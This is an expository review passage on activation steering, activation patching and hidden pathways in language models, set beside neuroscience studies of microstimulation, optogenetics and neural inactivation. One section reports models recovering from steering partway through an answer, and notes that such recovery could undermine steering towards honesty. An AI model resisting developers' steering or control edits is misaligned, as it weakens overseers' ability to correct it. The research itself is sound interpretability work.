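In the models with two core neurons, slightly weakening both changed the downstream units by more than the sum of the separate effects. When only one was weakened, the other still carried some of the signal. Ablating components one at a time can therefore understate the role of each, so a fair test also ablates each component together with its likely substitutes.

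### Recovery in the middle of an answer

Some models recover from steering partway through a response, even though the steering is still applied at every token. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while amplifying an unrelated SAE feature. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked how to calculate probabilities while being steered towards body positions. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying, then said it had made a mistake and explained probability. The second attempt scored 75 out of 100 for relevance, compared with 0 for the first, though it contained a stray reference to a law of optics.

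Llama 3.3 70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies and gave a better answer than its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved their answers in fewer than 1% of replies. Without steering, none of 7,892 replies contained a restart. These counts miss any recovery that the model did not put into words.

The model may not need to detect the steering itself, because reading its own off-topic text can be enough to prompt a correction. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to the same model without steering, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering in a matched comparison. Steering made recovery harder, since about 95% of the unsteered restarts succeeded but only about half of the steered ones did.

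It is less clear why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. The steered model's text scored 8.7 for relevance with no passage to continue from, 30.4 when it continued from an on-topic passage written without steering, and 54.5 after its own correction. The correction may provide better context than an ordinary passage, or it may engage an internal process that helps the model resist steering. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 SAE features that distinguish on-topic from off-topic replies. Ablating them reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of replies, while ablating comparable random features did not reduce recoveries.

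A prompt can make a model recover from steering much more often. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to stop if it noticed itself going off topic, successful recoveries rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. They did not test steering towards honesty or other safety-relevant traits, but a developer who scores only the first few sentences of a reply could miss recoveries in those cases too. Repeating the test with any prompt that tells the model to check its work would also be sensible.

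### Activations that no text would produce

Even patching, which copies values from real texts, can create an unnatural activation. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that differences of means, SAE reconstructions and distributed alignment search also produced unnatural activations.

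Divergence is harmless for many purposes if it does not affect the rest of the network, as when the next weight matrix maps the added vector to zero. But it is harmful when it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the same kind.

They illustrate this with a small network that chooses class A if any of three units is active, and class B otherwise. One unit computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is zero for all four natural activations: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for B. Subtracting the mean B activation from the mean A activation gives the steering vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit's output is now 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, so the network chooses A, but only through a unit that is never active on natural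 inputs. Adding the same vector to the other B activation also produces A. This happens through a unit that natural A inputs also use.

Grant and colleagues suggest moving an edited activation back to the nearest mixture of natural ones. In both cases here, that mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are inactive and the network chooses B. The correction removes the misleading result, but it also undoes the edit that worked through an ordinary unit.

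*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) shows that a related problem can arise even in a purely linear network. Let h₁ be 1 or −1 depending on some concept, but have no effect on the output. Let h₂ be 0 on every natural input, and let the output contain the term 2·h₂. Suppose a target activation (h₁, h₂) = (−1, 0) is patched from a source (1, 0), but only along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2. Their projections on v are −1/√2 and 1/√2, so the patch adds √2 · v = (1, 1). The result is (0, 1), which raises the output by 2.

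h₁ supplied the difference between the texts, and h₂ turned that difference into an effect through a normally dormant pathway. The effect misleadingly suggests that v carries the concept and that the model uses it. Patching the whole activation exposes the problem, because it gives (1, 0) and does not change the output. Ahmad and colleagues note that other researchers dispute the claim that subspace patching works through dormant pathways in practice.

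Such an edit has a real effect, and a developer who only wants control might accept it. But it may also change the model's behaviour in situations that nobody has tested. Grant and colleagues extend their small network with a third answer, C, which depends on a signal from the context. For the first B activation, the unedited network chooses C only if the signal exceeds 1.25. The edit lowers this threshold to 0.75. If every test used signals below 0.75, the edit would appear only to change B to A.

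In another artificial task, Grant and colleagues trained distributed alignment search on some classes and tested it on others. The further its edits moved activations from the natural distribution, the worse it worked on the new classes (R² = 0.73). They reduced this divergence by adding a training term that keeps edited activations close to natural ones with the same intended values. They caution that reducing the divergence lowers the risk of activating a hidden pathway but does not remove it.

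### How hard to push

Weak steering has little effect and strong steering makes the text incoherent, so the useful strengths lie in between. Thresholds in later layers may explain this. A unit that computes ReLU(x − 0.5), for example, outputs zero until x exceeds 0.5. Suppose a steering vector has a cosine similarity of 1 with the intended feature and 0.1 with each of a hundred unrelated features. The intended feature crosses the threshold when the vector's length exceeds 0.5. The unrelated features cross it when the length exceeds 5, and all hundred then begin to affect the output at once.

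In a real model, the range of strengths that works differs from feature to feature. When McKenzie and colleagues used the same strength for every feature, the restart rate never exceeded 2.7%, compared with 7.4% when they set the strength for each one. They attribute the gap to features that the common strength pushed too hard or not hard enough. Tests that use one strength for all features can therefore make some features look useless when they only need a different strength.

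Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested the robustness of SAE steering more generally by trying to reproduce Anthropic's 2024 findings with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Anthropic had reported that SAE features of its Claude 3 Sonnet model were interpretable and could steer it. For example, setting a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its highest observed value changed the model's advice on reaching a nearby shop from walking to walking across the bridge. In the reproduction, basic feature extraction and steering worked, but steering was sensitive to layer, strength and context, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart. They conclude that current methods are often not reliable enough for safety-critical uses.

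These experiments cannot show how well steering works in Claude, because they rely on the assumption that different models learn similar features. But they reveal a problem with using steering to check a feature's label. One successful demonstration is weak evidence for the label if the feature produces the expected topic only at a well-chosen layer and strength.

In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) provide evidence that the best steering strength does not always keep activations natural. They fine-tuned three models on questions and answers, varying the share of facts that the original model did not know. The larger that share, the worse the models did on other factual questions. The MoRFI method looks for SAE features whose activation rises or falls steadily as the share increases, then tests each by steering. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

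| Model | Fine-tuned on known facts | Fine-tuned on unknown facts | Same model, best single feature steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3 | 17.8 | 23.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36.0 | 19.1 | 22.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.9 | 15.7 | 21.9 |

Dimakopoulos and colleagues found that the best interventions pushed features far past their level in the model trained on known facts, which suggests that steering did not work by simply reversing the damage from training on unknown facts. For Llama, the push was 0.7 times as long as an average activation. Training on unknown facts had lowered the activation of the best features for Llama and Mistral, yet the most effective intervention pushed against those features, which should take the model even further from the one trained on known facts.

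Dimakopoulos and colleagues suggest that later layers may correct imprecise edits and guide many different activations towards similar outputs. If so, the same absorption that makes weak steering fail would allow strong steering to work even when it is imprecise. The edits might also work through pathways the model does not normally use. We cannot tell from the accuracy figures which explanation is right.

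Requiring natural activations is therefore too strict a rule for choosing a control target, though it still makes sense for anyone trying to learn how the model works. Most of the MoRFI gains carried over to questions that the researchers had not used to set the strengths. But those questions were of the same kind, and more than half of the answers that Llama's best feature recovered were about countries or capitals. The edit could still have caused a dormant change that affects other tasks, so an edit this large needs testing on quite different tasks before anyone relies on it.

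## When stimulating neurons changes an animal's choice

Neuroscientists edited activity in working brains long before anyone steered a language model, and their edits fail in some of the same ways. They usually use microstimulation, which passes a small current through a fine electrode to make nearby neurons fire. Because they can record only a tiny part of the brain and have no gradient for predicting an edit's effect, they train an animal on a simple task and test whether the current changes its choices.

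Recordings alone would not answer the question, because neurons can carry information that doesn't reach perception. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015), a review of stimulation in visual cortex, gives the example of neurons that respond consistently to certain pairs of images, one for each eye, as if they differed in depth, even though the viewer has no coherent impression of depth.

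### A current that counts as motion

Salzman, Britten and Newsome introduced the classic design in 1990. They worked in area MT (also called V5), a part of the monkey's visual cortex where more than 90% of neurons are selective for the direction of motion, each firing most for its preferred direction. Neurons with similar preferred directions are grouped in narrow columns, so a current applied at one point mostly excites neurons that share a preference.

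The monkey kept its eyes on a fixed point while a patch of dots appeared elsewhere on the screen for about a second. Some dots moved together in one direction and the rest appeared at random positions. The monkey then looked at one of two lights to report the direction, and got a drink if it was right. Before each session, the researchers used an electrode to record from a cluster of neurons and find its preferred direction and its receptive field, the part of the view it responds to. They placed the dots in the receptive field and moved them in either the preferred direction or the opposite one. On a random half of the trials, they passed 10 µA (millionths of an ampere) through the electrode while the dots were visible.

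To measure the effect, researchers fit a curve to the animal's choices:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx + λI))

P is the probability that the monkey chooses the preferred direction, and x is the percentage of dots moving together, which is positive for the preferred direction and negative for the opposite one. I is 1 when the current is on and 0 when it is off, and a, b and λ are fitted constants. If a = 0, b = 0.1 and λ = 1, then when the dots have no overall motion, the monkey chooses the preferred direction 50% of the time without the current and 73% with it. The ratio λ/b is then 10, so the current has the same effect as making another 10% of the dots move in the preferred direction.

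*Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) reports results from stimulating 62 sites in three monkeys. The current changed choices significantly at 30 sites, and at 29 of them it shifted choices towards the neurons' preferred direction. By chance, only about three sites would have shown a significant effect, with neither direction favoured. At one site the current affected choices as much as an extra 7.7% of the dots moving together, and at another as much as an extra 20.1%. These are large effects, since in one session without stimulation a monkey needed only about 6% of the dots to move together to be right 82% of the time.

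Two results suggest that the current changed what the monkey saw instead of moving its eyes. The positions of the lights varied from site to site and had no consistent relation to the neurons' preferred direction. The effect also shrank or vanished when the dots were outside the stimulated neurons' receptive field, although the monkey still had to make the same kind of eye movement.

Alternatively, the monkeys may have noticed the current and treated it as a cue. But they had no reason to follow it, because they were rewarded only for reporting the dots correctly, and the bias lost them drinks. Cicmil and Krug also argue from the trials without current, on which the monkeys leaned towards the opposite direction, apparently to give the two responses about equally often over the session. A monkey that could tell which trials had the current would have done better by correcting for it only on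 those trials.

### Strength and neighbours

The effect depended on the precise strength of the current and position of the electrode. Cicmil and Krug report that raising the current to 80 µA removed the bias and made the monkeys worse at the task overall. Moving the electrode by about 0.1 mm also removed the bias. In one case, Newsome and colleagues stimulated two sites 0.25 mm apart whose neurons preferred opposite directions, and the monkey's choices shifted in opposite directions.

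Earlier measurements suggested that 10 µA directly excites neurons within about 85 µm of the electrode's tip, roughly the size of a column. A much larger current probably reaches columns with other preferences and adds noise. Steering vectors also have a limited range of useful strengths, but a larger α only adds more of the same vector, and the damage comes from how later layers respond to it.

Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006), in *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization*, applied the same design to a more complex category. Inferotemporal cortex (IT) is a late stage of the visual system, and some of its neurons respond more to faces than to other things. Two monkeys saw noisy images for 54 milliseconds and had to judge whether each showed a face. Before stimulating a site, the researchers measured its selectivity:

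d′ = (mean response to faces − mean response to other images) / typical spread of the responses

Afraz and colleagues called a site face-selective if its d′ was above 1. A site has a d′ of 1 if, for example, it fires 60 times on average for faces and 40 times for other images, with a standard deviation of 20 in both cases. Stimulation with 50 µA shifted choices towards "face" at 19 of the 31 face-selective sites, but at only one of the other 55, which had a d′ of 0.94. It did not shift choices significantly towards "not a face" at any site.

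The effect also depended on when the current was applied, and was clearest between 50 and 100 milliseconds after the image appeared, when the first visual signals reach IT. In that window, the correlation between a site's selectivity and the size of the shift was 0.64. In the first 50 milliseconds, before the signals arrive, it was 0.15 and not significant.

In this experiment, a site's selectivity for faces predicted the effect of stimulating it fairly well. Elazar and colleagues found a weaker relationship in BERT, where probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from deletion. But they compared six different properties, whereas Afraz and colleagues compared many sites for a single property that the task required. The correlation across sites also includes the non-selective ones, so part of it is just the difference between selective and non-selective sites.

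Stimulating a face-selective site shifted choices much more when the surrounding sites were also face-selective, presumably because the current then excited fewer neurons that were irrelevant to the task. Similarly, a good steering direction has to affect the intended feature more than unrelated ones. In a model, however, neighbouring numbers in an activation need not have anything in common, and a researcher can change any combination of them exactly.

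### The same neurons in another task

Neurons can carry the information needed for a judgement without influencing it. MT neurons respond to motion and also to disparity, the small difference between an object's positions in the two eyes' images, which indicates its depth. Cicmil and Krug describe an experiment by Uka and DeAngelis with two depth tasks. In the coarse task, monkeys looked at a point and judged whether dots shown in visual noise were nearer or further away than that point. In the fine task, they judged small differences in depth between a patch and the ring around it. Stimulating MT biased the coarse judgements but not the fine ones.

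Some of the MT neurons were sensitive enough to account for the monkeys' performance in the fine task, so a lack of precision does not explain the result. Uka and DeAngelis suggest that most MT neurons signal depth relative to the point of gaze, whereas the fine task requires comparing the depths of two adjacent surfaces. Many neurons in V4, another visual area, encode that comparison, and stimulating V4 biased fine judgements in a separate study.

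Area MSTd is a second example. Its neurons respond to the direction an animal is heading, based on both the flow of the visual scene and signals from the balance organs in the inner ear. Stimulation biased monkeys' judgements of heading when they relied on vision but not when they relied on balance. *Temporal and spatial properties of vestibular signals for perception of self-motion* concludes that MSTd seems to be critical only for the visual judgement. This is a weaker case of unused information than the depth experiment because the stimulated sites generally had weak tuning to balance signals, as Cicmil and Krug point out.

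A site's influence can even depend on a property irrelevant to the task. DeAngelis and Newsome (2004), in *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, returned to motion judgements and measured how strongly each stimulated site was tuned to depth. For this comparison, they showed the dots at a depth that made the site respond strongly. At one site with weak depth tuning, the current shifted the animal's choices as much as moving 38.7% of the dots in the site's preferred direction would have. At another with strong depth tuning, it had no significant effect.

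| Monkey | Sites | Correlation between depth tuning and the effect on motion choices | Threshold for judging motion without current (% of dots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 38 | −0.69 | 21.5 |
| T | 36 | −0.52 | 22.8 |
| R | 28 | −0.03 | 16.1 |

Monkeys S and T seem to have relied mainly on neurons that were not tuned to depth, while monkey R also used neurons that were. R was the best at the task, perhaps because it used more neurons, but three animals are too few to tell. When monkey T later did a depth task, stimulation instead had larger effects at sites with strong depth tuning.

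Recording motion signals would probably not have shown which sites would affect the animal's choice when stimulated. In 571 other recordings from MT, DeAngelis and Newsome found no significant relation between how well a site distinguished directions and how strongly it was tuned to depth. They did not measure full direction tuning at the stimulated sites, but they stimulated only sites where it appeared strong. Their result may also explain why stimulation had no significant effect at about half the sites in the original experiment, in which nobody had measured depth tuning.

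Language models pose the same problem when an accurate probe finds a direction that the output doesn't depend on. But models are easier to study in two ways. Researchers can compute the gradient of the output with respect to the activations, and every copy of a model uses its activations in the same way, whereas monkeys S and R differed in how they used their neural activity.

Some tasks require an animal to judge a combination of properties. Krug and colleagues showed monkeys a transparent rotating cylinder made of dots, whose front and back surfaces moved in opposite directions. Stimulating a site in MT that responds most to rightward motion close to the viewer strengthens the signal that the front surface is moving right, so the monkey more often reports that rotation. Stimulating a site that responds most to rightward motion further away strengthens the signal that the back surface is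 moving right, so the monkey more often reports the opposite rotation. Both sites respond most to rightward motion, so their preferred direction alone would not be enough to predict either result.

The same 20 µA current had a larger effect in the cylinder task than in a simpler depth task, although the sites had similar depth tuning. Cicmil and Krug suggest that fewer neurons carry the combination of motion and depth than depth alone, so the current drives a larger share of them. If a current excites 100 neurons, it changes 1% of the evidence when the animal averages over 10,000 neurons, and 5% when it averages over 2,000. By the same reasoning, a small edit to a model should have less effect on information stored in many places.

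*Reward modulates the effect of visual cortical microstimulation on perceptual decisions* reports that stimulation influenced decisions less when a larger reward was available. At one site in a cylinder task, the reduction was about 30%. The direction of the bias stayed the same.

Kumar, Mergan and Vogels (2022), in *It is not just the category*, found a much less predictable effect. They stimulated a region that responds more to bodies, including those of four-legged animals, than to other images. This changed how monkeys distinguished animals, faces and houses from objects, although the researchers had expected it to change only the judgements about animals. The effect also depended on where on the screen the monkey had to look to give its answer.

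Kumar and colleagues used 150 µA in these two-choice tasks, three times the current that Afraz and colleagues used on face-selective sites. The current may have spread to neurons with other preferences, but that can't fully explain why the answer's position mattered. In the one monkey where they tested it, moving the electrode by millimetres changed the effect, so the current was not disturbing the whole region equally. So even where most neurons prefer one category, stimulation may do more than add evidence for that category.

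### Learning to use the signal

In these experiments, the current added to activity that an image had already caused. Monkeys can also learn to detect the current by itself. They need little training to report strong stimulation of primary visual cortex (V1), where visual signals first reach the cortex, but thousands of trials to reliably detect stimulation elsewhere in visual cortex.

After that training, they can detect small currents in every visual area that researchers have tested. Cicmil and Krug report thresholds from about 6 µA in V1 to 11 µA in IT. So if a current has no effect on an untrained animal, the reason may only be that the animal has not learned to use the signal.

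The brain may slowly change its connections until the monkey can feel the signal. Or the monkey may feel something from the start but take a long time to link the odd sensation with a reward. A sudden realisation is unlikely, because performance improves gradually. Monkeys cannot describe what they feel, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

Human patients can describe what stimulation makes them see, and V1 is the most reliable place to stimulate in humans too. Patients usually report a small spot of light. Stimulating other visual areas gives more varied results. One patient saw a "blue, purple colour" when researchers stimulated a colour-sensitive site, and later recordings from the same electrode showed that the site responded most to blue-purple. In one study, stimulation at two-thirds of the face-selective sites made patients see faces or briefly stopped them naming familiar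 ones. In another, stimulating a region known for its response to faces produced only a simple spot of light or nothing.

Learning to detect the current can make an animal's sight worse. Ni and Maunsell trained monkeys to detect 6 to 10 µA at small sites in V1. The monkeys then needed stronger visual stimuli to see anything in the matching part of their view. After more practice on the visual task, their sight recovered, but they became worse at detecting the current. The recovery suggests that the electrode had not simply damaged the tissue. Cicmil and Krug conclude that only a limited range of activity patterns in the cortex can guide behaviour at one time.

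Ordinary steering has no counterpart to this learning, because the model's weights normally stay fixed. Repeating an ineffective edit thousands of times won't make it effective. A developer could fine-tune the model while applying the edit, but would then have to check whether the model had become worse at something else, as Ni and Maunsell did with their animals.

Without training, stimulation may work only when combined with a natural signal. *Multi-area recordings and optogenetics in the awake, behaving marmoset* describes a test that used light to make neurons in area V6 fire. The light alone did not significantly change how often the marmosets moved their eyes to report a stimulus, though the result was close to the threshold for significance (p = 0.052). The light had a clear effect when paired with a faint image.

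A threshold somewhere between V6 and the eye movement would explain this. In the earlier example of a unit that computes ReLU(x − 0.5), adding 0.3 to x has no effect by itself, but if the input already supplies 0.3, the unit's output becomes 0.1. For the same reason, a steering edit that fails on a neutral prompt may work on one that already brings the model close to the behaviour.

### Choosing neurons one at a time

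An electrode excites whichever neurons are near its tip, but light can stimulate chosen neurons even when unrelated ones lie between them. In optogenetics, researchers give neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein, so that light makes them fire. A hologram can split a laser beam and aim it at several neurons at once. A second protein glows when a neuron is active, so researchers can record from hundreds of neurons, choose a few based on their recorded activity, and stimulate only those.

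Rodrigues-Vaz, Athalye and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal ensembles specify and control granular forelimb actions*, used this method to change behaviour. Mice pushed or pulled a fixed joystick. The researchers recorded from the striatum, a deep brain region involved in movement, and trained a linear classifier to tell pushes from pulls. They selected the 4 to 11 neurons with the largest weights for each action. The system could start stimulating either group about 2 milliseconds after a mouse began to push or pull.

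Stimulating the "pull" neurons during a pull increased the pull's force, and stimulating the "push" neurons during a push increased the push's force. Stimulating either group during the other action did not increase that action's force. A general boost to movement would have strengthened both actions, whichever group the researchers stimulated. The result held for two types of neuron that textbooks describe as opposites, one promoting movement and the other suppressing it.

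The paper's title slightly overstates this result. The stimulation strengthened an action the mouse had already started, which is evidence that these neurons control the action's force. If stimulation turned a push into a pull, or started either action in a mouse at rest, that would be better evidence that they specify which action occurs.

Classifier weights worked here, even though the linear probe was among the worst steering methods in AxBench. One likely reason is that Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues also checked that the chosen neurons were active during the matching action, and that stimulating them moved the population's activity the right way along the classifier's direction. Stimulating a group of neurons resembles adding a steering vector, except that this kind of light can only make neurons fire more, whereas a vector raises some activations and lowers others.

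The next study changed neural activity but not behaviour. In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the hypothalamus that earlier work had linked to aggression in mice. While a mouse watched other mice fight, the activity of these neurons varied mainly along two dimensions. Activity built up and persisted along one dimension, and rose briefly and faded along the other. Vinograd and colleagues then removed the other mice and stimulated five neurons at a time, choosing those that contributed most to one dimension or the other.

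A simple model shows what they expected. If activity fades with time constant τ, the fraction left after t seconds is e^(−t/τ). Suppose each pulse of light adds 1 unit of activity and the pulses come 20 seconds apart. With τ = 100 seconds, 82% of the activity is left when the next pulse arrives, so the first three peaks are 1, 1.82 and 2.49. With τ = 5 seconds, less than 2% is left, so every peak is close to 1.

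The neurons behaved much as the simple model predicts. The effects of pulses to the five "persistent" neurons added up, although the activity stopped growing after the third pulse, which the model does not predict. The rise also appeared in neurons that the laser had not targeted. The effects of pulses to the five "transient" neurons faded each time. When the researchers first moved the activity along the persistent dimension and then stimulated the transient neurons, the activity returned to its new position rather than the original baseline. Stimulating randomly chosen neurons outside both groups had no effect on either dimension.

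None of this visibly changed the mouse's behaviour. Its head was fixed and it had no opponent, so it could hardly have shown aggression. The experiment provides causal evidence about how the neural activity sustains itself, but not about whether pushing that activity along the persistent dimension makes a mouse more aggressive.

The experiment does show why two groups of the same size can respond very differently to the same stimulation. The effect of an edit to a language model likewise depends on the later layers, but activity in a transformer doesn't keep circulating after a pulse. An edit at one token can influence later ones only if they attend to that position or if it changes the text the model writes. This is one reason researchers usually add a steering vector at every token.

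A signal may also spread to other regions without affecting behaviour. Abdeladim, Jagadisan and colleagues built a microscope that can stimulate chosen neurons in one area of a mouse's cortex while recording from thousands in others (*Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope*, 2026). In one experiment they stimulated different groups of 3 to 20 neurons in a visual area called LM, then trained a classifier to identify which group they had stimulated.

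Using all the recorded neurons, the classifier was right 88% of the time, where chance was 50%. Its accuracy fell to 73% without the stimulated neurons and to 65% with only neurons outside LM. Information about which group was stimulated therefore reached other visual areas, although the evidence comes from four sessions in two mice. The experiment gave the mice no choice to make, so it would take a behavioural task to find out whether they can use that information.

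## When neurons predict a choice without causing it

A monkey that sees the same moving dots twice may give two different answers. Its neurons' responses also vary between viewings, and some neurons fire slightly more before one answer than before the other. Neuroscientists use a measure called choice probability to describe how well this variation predicts the choice. Among trials with identical stimuli, it is the chance that a random trial ending in the neuron's preferred choice has a higher spike count than a random trial ending in the other choice. If the neuron's firing is unrelated to the choice, the value is 0.5.

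Suppose a neuron that prefers rightward motion fires 10, 12 and 14 times on three trials that end in "right", and 8, 11 and 13 times on three that end in "left". There are nine ways to pair a "right" trial with a "left" one, and the "right" trial has the higher count in six of them, so the choice probability is 6/9, or 0.67. The stimulus has to be the same on every trial. Otherwise any neuron that responds to motion would predict the choice, because the motion affects both the neuron's firing and the choice.

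*Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (Hou, Laamerad and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible explanations for a value above 0.5. The neuron may contribute to the decision, so that a few extra spikes make one answer more likely. The decision may form in another part of the brain, which sends signals back to the neuron. Or something else, such as the reward on the previous trial or a plan to move the eyes, may affect both the neuron and the choice. These can occur together, and feedback may help to settle a decision that is still forming.

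A simple model shows why choice probability is a poor measure of influence. Suppose the animal chooses "right" whenever some internal total D is above zero, and a neuron's spike count has a correlation of r with D. If both follow a normal distribution, then

choice probability = ½ + (2/π) · arcsin(r/√2)

If D is the sum of 100 neurons that vary independently and by equal amounts, each neuron's correlation with D is 0.1, which gives a choice probability of only 0.545. But together these neurons completely determine the choice, and silencing all of them would leave the animal guessing. If D instead depends on a single neuron A, silencing a neuron B that has no connection to the decision would change nothing. Yet if half of each neuron's variance comes from a shared source, B's correlation with D is 0.5 and its choice probability is 0.73.

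### Silencing MT and LIP

Two areas of the monkey brain, MT and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), seem to come close to these cases. Stimulating MT biases judgements of motion. LIP neurons fire when the animal is about to look at a particular place. While a monkey watches moving dots and prepares to look at one of two targets, the firing of LIP neurons steadily rises or falls, and it changes faster when the motion is stronger. A running total of the evidence would change in the same way, so in an influential model LIP adds up the motion signals from MT, or at least reflects that sum.

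In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) recorded from both areas while two monkeys judged the direction of motion. They then injected muscimol, a drug that stops nearby neurons from firing. Recordings next to the injection showed that the neurons had stopped firing, and they estimated that the drug silenced all neurons within about 2.5 mm.

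| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Mean choice probability | 0.54 (90 neurons) | 0.70 (96 neurons) |
| Sessions with silencing | 6 | 21 |
| Change in sensitivity to motion | −68.5% | −3.7% (not significant, p = 0.16) |
| Bias towards one answer | no systematic change | no significant change (p = 0.93) |

Sensitivity here is the slope of the curve relating motion strength to the monkey's choices. If a monkey is normally right 88% of the time on a stimulus, a 68.5% cut in the slope lowers this to 65%, while a 3.7% cut lowers it only to 87%. In three of the MT sessions, Katz and colleagues also moved the stimulus to a part of the view that the silenced neurons did not cover. Performance recovered, so the drug had not just made the monkeys drowsy or inattentive.

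The two choice probabilities are not quite comparable. The researchers counted MT spikes while the motion was visible. For LIP, their methods section gives a counting window that ended 100 milliseconds before the eye movement, although a figure caption gives the motion period for both areas. If the methods section is right, LIP's higher value may partly reflect a decision the monkey had already made or an eye movement it was about to make.

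A control task showed that the drug affected LIP. The monkeys saw two targets flash and could look towards either one for a reward. Each side of the brain mainly handles the opposite side of the view, and after an injection the monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the injection about 9% less often. Their eye movements towards it also became less accurate. Without this control, an ineffective injection could have explained the null result. Liu's check that his steering code could change refusals served the same purpose. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* mentions a similar pattern in rodents, where silencing the parietal cortex affected free choices but not perceptual judgements.

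Katz and colleagues also looked for signs that other areas had taken over LIP's role. Performance did not change within or across sessions. In 13 sessions they tested the monkeys while the drug was still flowing in, and again found no systematic change. They found the same in six more experiments, where they put both targets on the affected side to make the monkey rely less on the other hemisphere. They concluded that LIP's decision signals are probably not critical for this judgement and may come from feedback or from long training.

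### Effects that fade while the neurons stay silent

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues thought the earlier injections might have been too small (*Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, 2022). They first mapped the part of LIP whose neurons keep firing while a monkey remembers where to look, and found that it spanned 6 to 10 mm. They then silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as Katz and colleagues had. Two monkeys judged the direction of dots, and two judged which of two flashes came first. Three received muscimol. The fourth had an engineered receptor in its LIP neurons that let a drug injected under the skin suppress them.

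In the first 100 trials after the first treatment, all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often than before. The bias then shrank and had nearly disappeared by trial 500, although recordings showed that the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from one session to the next. The recovery was specific to the task the monkeys had been doing. When Jeurissen and colleagues offered two of the monkeys a treat on each side at the end of the experiment, both still strongly preferred the one on the unaffected side.

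The researchers showed the recovery within a session by pooling sessions that had a significant bias in the first 100 trials. This probably exaggerates the decline in bias a little, because some of those early biases were partly luck. But the trend was very clear in three of the four monkeys (p < 10⁻⁵), and chance is unlikely to explain it.

Stimulation also suggests that LIP has some influence. Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006), in *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, passed a current through clusters of LIP neurons that represented one of the two targets, and the monkeys chose that target slightly more often. According to Jeurissen and colleagues, response times also changed by about the amount expected if the current had added to a running total of evidence. Katz and colleagues reply that a current can spread along nerve fibres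 to other areas, and that other accounts of the decision could explain the same effects.

Both groups therefore accept that silencing LIP can bias choices away from one side, but they disagree about whether LIP weighs the evidence. A monkey that neglects the left of its view will choose the left target less often even if LIP plays no part in judging motion, and Jeurissen and colleagues compare the effect to a change in the prior odds or the value of the targets. Silencing did not consistently reduce sensitivity, which Jeurissen and colleagues argue is expected when the LIP in the other hemisphere still represents the evidence for both answers. The bias was larger in the task with flashes, where one of the flashes appeared on the affected side, so some of the bias may come from the monkey failing to notice that flash.

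The size of the injection is also open to argument. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* points out that a small injection may spare enough tissue to support the behaviour, while a large one may reach neighbouring areas and exaggerate the target's role. Jeurissen and colleagues add that the conspicuous moving elements in the earlier experiment may have discouraged monkeys from adding up evidence over time, in which case LIP would have had little role in the task. Katz and colleagues found no impairment with the classic dots either, but they tested these in only two experiments.

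Better recordings can narrow down what LIP activity represents. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (2026) describes a task in which monkeys first looked at a neutral target to report that they had finished deciding, then looked at one of two others to report the direction. This helps to distinguish a decision from the plan for a particular eye movement, but finding out whether the activity affects the choice would still require an intervention.

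Compensation can be much faster than in the LIP experiments, even in MT, an area whose importance is not in doubt. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) used a light-sensitive protein to suppress small clusters of MT neurons with similar preferred directions. In the first 500 trials of a session, suppression shifted choices away from the preferred direction by as much as a 3.5% change in the share of dots moving together would. Later in the session the shift was equivalent to 0.7%, which was within noise, although the light was suppressing the neurons more strongly. Most sessions, analysed as a whole, showed no reliable effect.

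The effect also depended on trial length. The shift was 4.7% when the motion and the light lasted less than about 350 milliseconds, but only 0.6%, and not significant, on longer trials. Long and short trials came in random order, so the monkey could not have known at the start how long a trial would last, and the early activity was equally suppressed in both. Learning from mistakes is not a good explanation either, since the monkeys earned about 4% more reward on trials with the light. Fetsch and colleagues speculate that later areas detect that the suppressed activity is abnormal and switch to other sources of evidence, at first only after a few hundred milliseconds and eventually from the start of the trial.

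Researchers have found one such source in mice. Neurons in the premotor cortex hold the plan for an upcoming movement. When researchers briefly silenced much of this area in one hemisphere, the activity that represented the plan quickly returned, but it did not return when they silenced it in both hemispheres. Experiments that cut the connection between the hemispheres confirmed that each could hold the plan without the other. *Methods matter* gives a similar example from the control of eye movements. Animals that permanently lose either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus have only temporary difficulties, but those that lose both have lasting ones.

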